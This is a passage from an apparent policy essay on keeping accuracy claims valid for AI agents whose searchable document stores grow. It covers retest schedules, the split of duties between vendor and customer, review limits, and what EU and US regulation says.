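The agent lost 8 points over a sixteenfold increase, so s is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. With m at 4, the store could grow fourfold before the next test. But s is an estimate. If the true loss could be as large as 11 points, s would be 9.1 and the store could grow only about 2.7-fold, so retesting at each doubling is a reasonable choice. The file-searching agent on the simulated company archive lost 34 points per tenfold increase at the largest sizes. With m still at 4, it would need a retest after its store grew by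 only 31 percent.

An assurance case should count growth from the last full test, not from the last import. Ten imports of 10 percent each make a store 2.6 times as large, although none would look alarming on its own.

### When customers add the documents

Many companies buy an agent from a vendor and fill its store themselves. Neither party can then support the claim alone, because the vendor knows the model and the retriever but may never see the documents, and the customer may not notice when the vendor replaces the model.

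The vendor and the customer should each take on the duties that match what they control. The vendor publishes a tested range with every release, gives notice of model changes, and builds in a counter that warns the customer as the store nears the upper end of the range. It also supplies test software so that the customer can run the test without handing over confidential files. The customer records new sources and imports, marks outdated versions, keeps the answer keys current, grades live answers, and names a person authorized to switch the agent to its fallback. The contract should state that the vendor's accuracy figure no longer applies once the store leaves the tested range.

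Contracts have to cover much of this because the law leaves gaps. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, notes that the Act does not appear to require that customer to tell the original provider. A vendor could therefore keep quoting an accuracy figure for a system its customer has since changed. Article 26 does require a customer that controls a high-risk system's input data to keep those data relevant and sufficiently representative. Documents loaded into a store probably count as input data, which the Act defines as the data from which a system produces its output, but the Act does not specifically mention retrieved documents.

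American regulators have not settled the question either. In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share the monitoring of medical devices that use generative AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Tighter limits for agents that act alone

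Staff who check drafts catch some of the silent errors. If the airline wants no more errors to reach customers after it removes that check, then

limit without review = limit with review × share of errors that reviewers miss

If reviewers miss half of the wrong drafts, the 9 percent limit for drafting becomes 4.5 percent for replies sent without review. The agent's measured error rate is already 5 percent at today's 40,000 chunks, so it may draft replies but should not send them unchecked. At 20,000 chunks the measured rate was 4 percent, but the interval reaches 6 percent, so the test doesn't show that the agent meets the lower limit at that size either. An agent can therefore be supported by tests for drafting across a wide range of store sizes, but not for acting alone at any of them.

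The airline can mix drafts it knows are wrong in with the real ones to measure how many errors reviewers miss. It should repeat this from time to time, because people who see mostly correct drafts may start to check less carefully.

The severity of an error also matters. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, describes a possible framework with two scales. One ranges from giving information to directing an action to taking it. The other measures the harm if a user relies on a wrong output. Under this framework, the airline might let the agent issue a $40 refund on its own but require approval for a $4,000 one. The airline should also use the stricter statistical rule for unreviewed actions and keep the agent's unreviewed output out of the searchable store.

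### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so they probably wouldn't cover the airline's refund agent. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Neither article mentions knowledge stores, but an agent that loses accuracy every year would have difficulty meeting the requirement for consistent performance.

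These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. As of July 2026, the European Commission still had to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

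A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Growth of a store could qualify if it lowered accuracy enough to affect compliance. But the definition does not make clear whether adding a document changes the system or only gives the same system new material to process. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture.

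The recital also exempts changes in systems that continue to learn after launch, if the provider determined those changes in advance and the assessment covered them. This arguably covers an agent that writes its own memory, but it fits an archive that staff fill by hand less well, because the exemption is for systems that adapt automatically.

CERRE lists adding data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risks. In one of its examples, a retailer gives a recruitment system staff reviews and attendance records, adds video analysis and starts using the system to decide staff promotions, which CERRE considers likely to be a substantial modification. It treats routine retraining on newer data of the same kind as harder to classify. By analogy, adding a new source to a store is more likely to count as a substantial modification than adding more documents of a familiar kind. CERRE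 also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, which would suit a store that grows a little every day.

The tested range could therefore have legal value. If the first assessment covers growth to 80,000 chunks from named sources, only growth within that limit and from those sources is a change that the provider foresaw.

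### NIST and the FDA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no binding rule on this. Its main contribution is a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, based on three workshops and 87 papers. They define monitoring as measuring an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which seems broad enough to include a knowledge store. They discuss drift and declining performance but do not single out store growth as a cause. They also report that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds, and they leave open who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. The airline therefore has to specify all of these in its claim.

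The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the closest thing to a ready-made method. It explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes each change, the method for making and testing it (with pass marks fixed beforehand), and its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but can face legal action for departing from the plan. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

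The guidance's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data and accepting the same kind of signal from a new scanner, but not adding documents to a searchable store. However, a plan may include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, and the FDA suggests setting boundaries for automatic ones. A maximum number of chunks and a list of permitted sources would be such boundaries. Whether growth needs authorisation at all depends on a more general test, which for many devices is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

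The FDA's 2026 discussion paper comes closer to addressing store growth. According to Hall Render, it lists updates to retrieval strategies among the changes a generative AI device may undergo, and discusses repeating the original tests after such a change. But a retrieval strategy is the device's method of searching, and store growth changes the material being searched. The paper is not guidance, and its comment period closed on 19 October 2026. When MedTech Dive reported on the paper, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, so there was no precedent to follow.

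### The cost of retesting

One objection is that no company can afford to retest at every step of growth. If the airline retested each time its store grew by 10 percent, it would run seven tests before the store doubled. At the token rates that Wang and colleagues measured on their full archive, one run of 500 questions would take about 3 million tokens with a single BM25 search, 50 million with an agent that uses BM25, and 450 million with the file-searching agent. People also have to check new distractors and update the answer keys. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may choose not to monitor their systems because of the cost.

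But retests do not have to follow a fixed calendar or a small fixed percentage of growth. If the airline adds 40,000 chunks a year and retests at each doubling, the tests fall after one, three and seven years, unless another trigger comes first. An agent can wait longer between retests if its measured reliability falls slowly as its store grows, or if it only suggests passages to trained staff instead of paying out money.

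The airline can also test in stages, first checking whether its retriever still finds the gold documents and running the full test only if recall has fallen. The first stage requires no answers from the reader model. This shortcut fails when new versions of policies have arrived, because the reader may have the new version and still follow the old one. European product guidance similarly allows a manufacturer not to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect, as CERRE explains. With a shared index, however, a new document can affect the ranking for almost any question, so the airline could skip its tests of payment limits but not its retrieval tests.

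This reply is weak because it assumes the slope stays the same. The file-searching agent's losses grew much faster at the largest sizes, so a schedule based on its earlier slope would have left far too long between tests. A slope measured with ordinary background documents is also a poor guide to a store that grows through new versions of its policies. The measured slope can justify longer gaps between tests inside the tested range, but not growth beyond it. A company that cannot afford to test a larger store can still cap the searchable part at the size it has tested, or keep a person checking every answer.
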